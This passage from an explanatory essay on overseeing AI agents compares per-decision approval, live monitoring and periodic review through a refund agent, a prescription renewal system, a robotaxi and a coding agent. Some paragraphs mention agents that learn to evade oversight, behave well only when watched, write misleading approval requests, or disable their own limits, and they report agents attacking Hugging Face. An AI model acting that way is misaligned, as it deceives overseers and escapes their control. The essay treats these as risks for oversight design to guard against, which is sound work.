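1 − (1 − 0.000001)^730,000 ≈ 52%

Monitoring the agent doesn't lower that figure. The shop could require approval for each action that might cause a leak or, better, deny the agent access to the full list.

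The supervisor needs to understand the work and have the authority to stop it without asking anyone. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim argue that a company should decide what the oversight is for before choosing the person. The supervisor has to know the subject if the aim is accuracy, or the rules if the aim is legal compliance. For a customer chatbot, they suggest experienced service staff. An engineer might notice that the refund agent had crashed but not that it had misapplied the returns policy.

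A supervisor who can handle one fault may be unable to cope if the same fault occurs in twenty shops on the same morning. Requiring approval helps here, because undecided cases wait. But this works only if waiting is safe, which it wasn't always for Waymo's cars at traffic signals that were out.

For monitoring to be enough, the system also has to stay in the conditions it was tested in. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger could take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts using it to take children to school, the plan no longer works, even though the software is the same. Similarly, a car that pulls over and waits for instructions may rely on a passenger to notice an error, so the same plan may not work for a delivery car with no passenger.

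Finally, monitoring is enough only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is watching. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies a risk that agents trained by trial and reward will learn to evade oversight. If an agent behaves well only when it can tell that somebody is checking, a sample with no problems is weak evidence about its other decisions. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing cases at random after the agent has finished them and comparing them with records the agent can't edit. Requiring approval for each decision only partly solves the problem, because a deceptive agent could also write a misleading request.

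### Live monitoring or periodic review?

Continuous monitoring and periodic review share most of these needs and differ mainly in speed. Under periodic review, a fault can continue for the whole interval before anyone looks, so the harm must still be repairable by then. Continuous monitoring is also better for faults that spread to every copy of a system at once, because the damage grows too fast to wait for the next review.

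Periodic review is sometimes better than live monitoring, even when a company could afford to monitor live. Someone watching the refund agent work can't know whether a customer will return a lamp three weeks later, but an auditor can find out by checking the warehouse records the next month. Neither live monitoring nor periodic review works if serious harm occurs before the evidence is available.

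### Seven questions to ask in order

The answers often differ between types of action within one system. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete list of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The list is meant for legal compliance, but it is also the right starting point here, because a company can use it to ask these questions about each type of action.

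1. If nobody watched, would limits and testing keep the harm acceptable? If so, use limits set in advance alone.
2. Can somebody recognise a failure, using evidence the system doesn't control? If not, don't deploy the system for this action.
3. Does the system have a good record in present conditions, including cases it couldn't have known anyone would check? If not, go to question 7.
4. Could a single act do serious harm that nobody can undo or make good? If so, go to question 7.
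5. If a fault began today, could people still put the harm right at the next scheduled review, at a cost the company accepts? If so, use periodic review.
6. Could a supervisor with the necessary knowledge and authority stop the system before the harm became permanent, even if every copy failed together? If so, use continuous monitoring.
7. Can a competent person judge each decision beforehand, with enough time, and without the wait doing serious harm? If so, use per-decision review. If not, don't deploy the system for this action. The company can narrow what the system may do and start again.

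A company could abuse the opening question by declaring its product harmless. Manheim and Homewood think some uses don't need oversight, such as a text adventure game whose models have their own filters. But they warn that developers may call entertainment harmless without thinking about what it could do. Even when limits are enough, somebody has to revisit them as conditions change.

The last question is strict because approval can be inadequate even when it is the only option left. The approver needs both time and the original evidence. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a machine from those who form it through the machine. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and considers the patient's history can disagree with the software's reading, but a surgeon who sees a patient's organs through a digital overlay depends on the overlay being right. Like the surgeon,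 a clerk who reads only the agent's summary of a claim depends on the summary being right.

### Four systems, split by action

The table applies the questions to the refund agent, a system that renews prescriptions, a robotaxi and a software agent that can change live computer systems. The arrangements it shows are judgments based on typical circumstances, and a company with better evidence might reasonably choose differently.

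| System | Action | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Pay up to $100 | Periodic review, with an automatic alarm on the hourly total | The shop can recall payments for five days |
| Refund agent | Pay more than $100 | Per-decision review | A fraudster may withdraw a large sum before the recall |
| Refund agent | Refuse a claim | Periodic review of a random sample, and a second decision by a clerk on request | Customers who don't complain leave no other trace |
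| Refund agent | Email a customer | A software block on other people's data, with periodic review | Nobody can unsend an email or read 2,000 a day |
| Prescription renewal | Renew hay fever tablets | Per-decision review at first, then periodic review | A mistake usually does limited harm |
| Prescription renewal | Renew a blood thinner | Per-decision review | A mistake can do permanent harm before an audit |
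| Prescription renewal | Start a new drug | No deployment | A record of renewals says little about new treatment |
| Robotaxi | Steer and brake | Limits and testing, with periodic review of crashes and near misses | No remote person can react in time |
| Robotaxi | Cross a confusing junction | Per-decision review, if the car can wait safely | The car has asked for help, and a person may understand the scene |
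| Robotaxi | Keep the fleet in service | Continuous monitoring | One event can affect hundreds of cars |
| Software agent | Edit code in a sandbox | Limits alone | The agent can't reach live systems |
| Software agent | Release code to live systems | Per-decision review, then continuous monitoring | A bad release can spread within minutes |
| Software agent | Delete backups or change its own permissions | No deployment | It could remove the means of recovery |

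Dinstein and Kim suggest that approving a reimbursement may need a human in the loop because it has financial consequences, while helping a customer find a form may need only periodic oversight. Requiring human approval seems too cautious for a $42 refund that the shop can take back, but it fits a $2,000 one. If only claims above $100 need approval, a clerk has time to read them properly.

Answering these questions may lead a company to redesign its system, as the email example shows. The shop can't undo the leak of a customer's address, so it can't rely on monitoring, but it also can't approve 2,000 emails a day. If separate software blocks any message that contains another customer's details, the remaining mistakes are mostly rude or confusing emails, which the shop can audit. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing such restrictions outside the language model, so that the model's errors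 can't weaken them.

Blood thinners are a difficult case because delay is also dangerous. A patient who runs out while waiting for a physician could have a stroke. Requiring approval works only if the system requests it early enough for a physician to answer before the tablets run out, and if somebody notices when no answer comes. This is a reason to separate the drugs that Utah's trial originally put on one list.

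The robotaxi company can't make up for unsafe steering and braking software by hiring more staff to watch it. It should carry passengers only if it can show before launch that the cars crash rarely enough, and it has to keep checking afterwards.

Whether a person has any control over the software agent depends on when it asks for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that a request made after an irreversible action is a notification. The same is true of an approval prompt that appears after a release has started. The review also suggests that people are often most useful at decision boundaries and when something unusual happens, but adds that the evidence doesn't show where to set the threshold, especially for someone who supervises many agents.

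Requiring approval for some actions and only monitoring others creates new gaps. A customer can divide a $300 claim into four smaller ones to avoid the clerk, so the auditor should add up claims by customer. Given the Washington collision, it seems unwise for the person who approves large refunds to watch the screen as well. If an agent passes work to other agents, the Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever runs the coordinating software keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

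### When to go back to approving decisions

The Singapore Consensus also recommends that companies relax approval requirements only as performance data show that an agent is reliable. Restoring those requirements deserves equal attention, because a system can lose the reliability that justified relaxing them.

Some triggers for manual review come from the system's behaviour. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes coordinating software that starts a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. The software pauses the action, shows a reviewer the context, records the reviewer's decision and continues as instructed. The refund shop could start a review this way when its error chart raises an alarm or the agent causes a near miss, such as an email that the software block stopped.

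The shop should also tighten review when the provider updates the model, when the returns policy changes, or when customers start using the agent for something new, even if nothing has gone wrong. It should do the same when the monitor breaks down, the trained supervisor is away, or reviewers start missing more of the planted failures. Any sign that the agent is hiding what it does should trigger tighter review immediately, because the shop's earlier records may also be misleading.

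The shop should require approval as soon as it suspects a problem and lift the requirement only after a new run of clean cases. This is hard to staff. One available clerk can check 160 refunds in an eight-hour day, so sending that clerk all 2,000 would bring back rubber-stamping. The plan therefore also has to slow the agent down, perhaps by letting the simple backup program pay the clearest claims while the rest wait.

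### Coverage, detection and remediation

Once the arrangements are running, the shop needs to know how much they achieve. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for organisations that have no better one:

coverage × detection × remediation

They mention it in a single clause and don't define the terms. One reasonable interpretation is that coverage is the share of failures that the oversight reaches, detection is the share of those that somebody notices, and remediation is the share of the noticed failures that somebody puts right. If the three rates are 90%, 70% and 80%, then

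0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

Of the refund agent's 40 daily mistakes, the oversight covers 36, and people notice about 25 of those and correct about 20. Half the mistakes therefore remain, even though each of the three rates sounds respectable. Raising detection to 90% would help more than raising coverage to 100%, because it would correct about six more mistakes a day instead of two.

The main thing the remediation rate leaves out is how severe each mistake is. If two of the 40 mistakes are leaked addresses, the rate for those two is zero, but the overall rate can still be 80%. The shop should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of harm. The rate also leaves out how long a fix takes, so a mistake fixed after three months counts the same as one fixed in three minutes.

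The measure also underrates periodic review. An auditor who reads 5% of decisions might correct only one mistake a day. But if that mistake shows that the system has misread a policy, correcting the misreading prevents hundreds of later errors, which the measure doesn't count.

The detection rate also leaves out the harm that oversight itself does, such as needless stops and correct decisions that a supervisor overturns. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection along with the quality of interventions, the time they take, the mental load on the overseer and how well the system recovers. All these figures depend on knowing how many failures there were. The shop can estimate that number by planting failures, but only for the kinds of failure it thought to plant.

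### Should institutions prove it first?

Some researchers would object that these questions give human oversight too much credit. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based his criticism of oversight policies on 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, which he compared with research on how people use algorithms. (A law journal published the paper in 2022.)

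Green's clearest example is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The state's supreme court let judges use the scores in sentencing and relied on their discretion to correct errors. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, judges have to use their discretion to catch its mistakes. Green cites evidence that judges often override such scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

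He proposes that a public agency justify in writing both the algorithm and the planned oversight. The agency would test the oversight in experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan.

A defender of oversight could reply that Green's evidence is mostly about a person judging one recommendation at a time, which is how he defines human oversight, and applies less to an auditor who compares thousands of decisions. The experiments he wants would also miss some later failures, because a short test can't reproduce months of boredom. And delaying an algorithm may leave the decision to people nobody has tested either. Green doesn't claim that current human decisions are good enough, and he points out that an agency can pursue other reforms.

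The reply narrows Green's conclusion about what people can do, but his demand for evidence still applies. A shop doesn't need public hearings before it automates refunds, but it can plant bad refund claims before launch to see whether its supervisor notices them.

Green considers how trustworthy the algorithm is and also how much the decision depends on individual judgment, which the seven questions miss. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work, perhaps with a supervisor. Suppose a widow missed the shop's return deadline because of a funeral. Under the seven questions, an agent could decide whether to accept her return, because the shop could reverse a refusal, but she has a good reason to want a person to decide.

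### When nobody can supervise the system

Manheim and Homewood object for a different reason, which is that adequate supervision may not exist for some systems. A system may act too fast, be too poorly understood, or fail in ways nobody thought to look for. They want developers to argue that their supervision is sufficient for each risk, because saying that a human is in the loop doesn't show that it is. They also think that if a company adopts controls without identifying the risks, those controls can do further harm by giving false assurance.

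Nobody can supervise a robotaxi's braking in real time, but a robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers would save lives even without a supervisor. Manheim and Homewood's position would allow such a car to be deployed, because they accept that a decision to deploy can rest on an honest analysis of risks and benefits.

Monitoring works for robotaxis because crashes are visible and people already count them. There is no comparable count of failures for a general-purpose agent with access to a company's live systems. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but didn't recognise what they meant. A good record for such an agent may only mean that nobody has found its failures. Manheim and Homewood's caution is therefore justified until the company restricts the agent to actions whose failures people can recognise.

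### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and argue that companies shouldn't build some agents at all. They rank systems by how much the model controls, from one that only produces text to one that writes and runs new code. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, and they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. Their examples include a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems.

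The paper's argument rules out different systems depending on which of its two definitions of "fully autonomous" is used. In the text, a fully autonomous system can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels omits the constraints and includes any agent that creates and executes new code. Under this broader definition, the argument would forbid ordinary coding agents, even in a sandbox. The claim that such agents have no clear benefit is hard to defend now that so many developers use them every day. The position is much stronger under the narrower definition, but many supporters of AI agents would already agree with it.

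Mitchell and colleagues also consider the reply that full autonomy might be necessary for artificial general intelligence, which its supporters hope could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether people should approve each action or monitor the system, because both are forms of control. The most practical consequence of their answer is that an agent should never be able to rewrite its own limits or switch off its monitor. The missile alarm shows the value of independent evidence as much as that of human judgment, since the people involved needed a second warning system to compare with the first.

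### Can intervention make things worse?

Some researchers worry instead that people will interfere too much. Dinstein and Kim, for example, expect constant human adjustment to add errors when software reduces noise and corrects colours in photographs by fixed criteria. Green warns that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion. The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled also support this concern.

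The danger grows as a system improves because there are fewer mistakes left to fix. Suppose a supervisor reads all 2,000 of the refund agent's daily decisions and corrects half its mistakes. If the agent makes 40 mistakes a day, the supervisor fixes 20, and does more good than harm only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 20 of the 1,960 correct decisions, or about 1%. If the agent makes two mistakes a day, the supervisor fixes one, and wrongly overturning just one of the 1,998 correct decisions cancels the gain.

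The weak point in this argument is its assumption that all errors are equally harmful. Preventing one leaked address could be worth delaying hundreds of refunds. A system that was reliable last month may also have become unreliable since, and a company that had stopped people from intervening could not respond.

The shop can account for both sides by limiting how the supervisor intervenes. If the agent has a good record, a supervisor who has only a hunch that a refund is wrong could hold it for ten minutes and check the warehouse record, but shouldn't overturn it. If the hunch is mistaken, the customer then has a short wait instead of possibly losing the whole refund.
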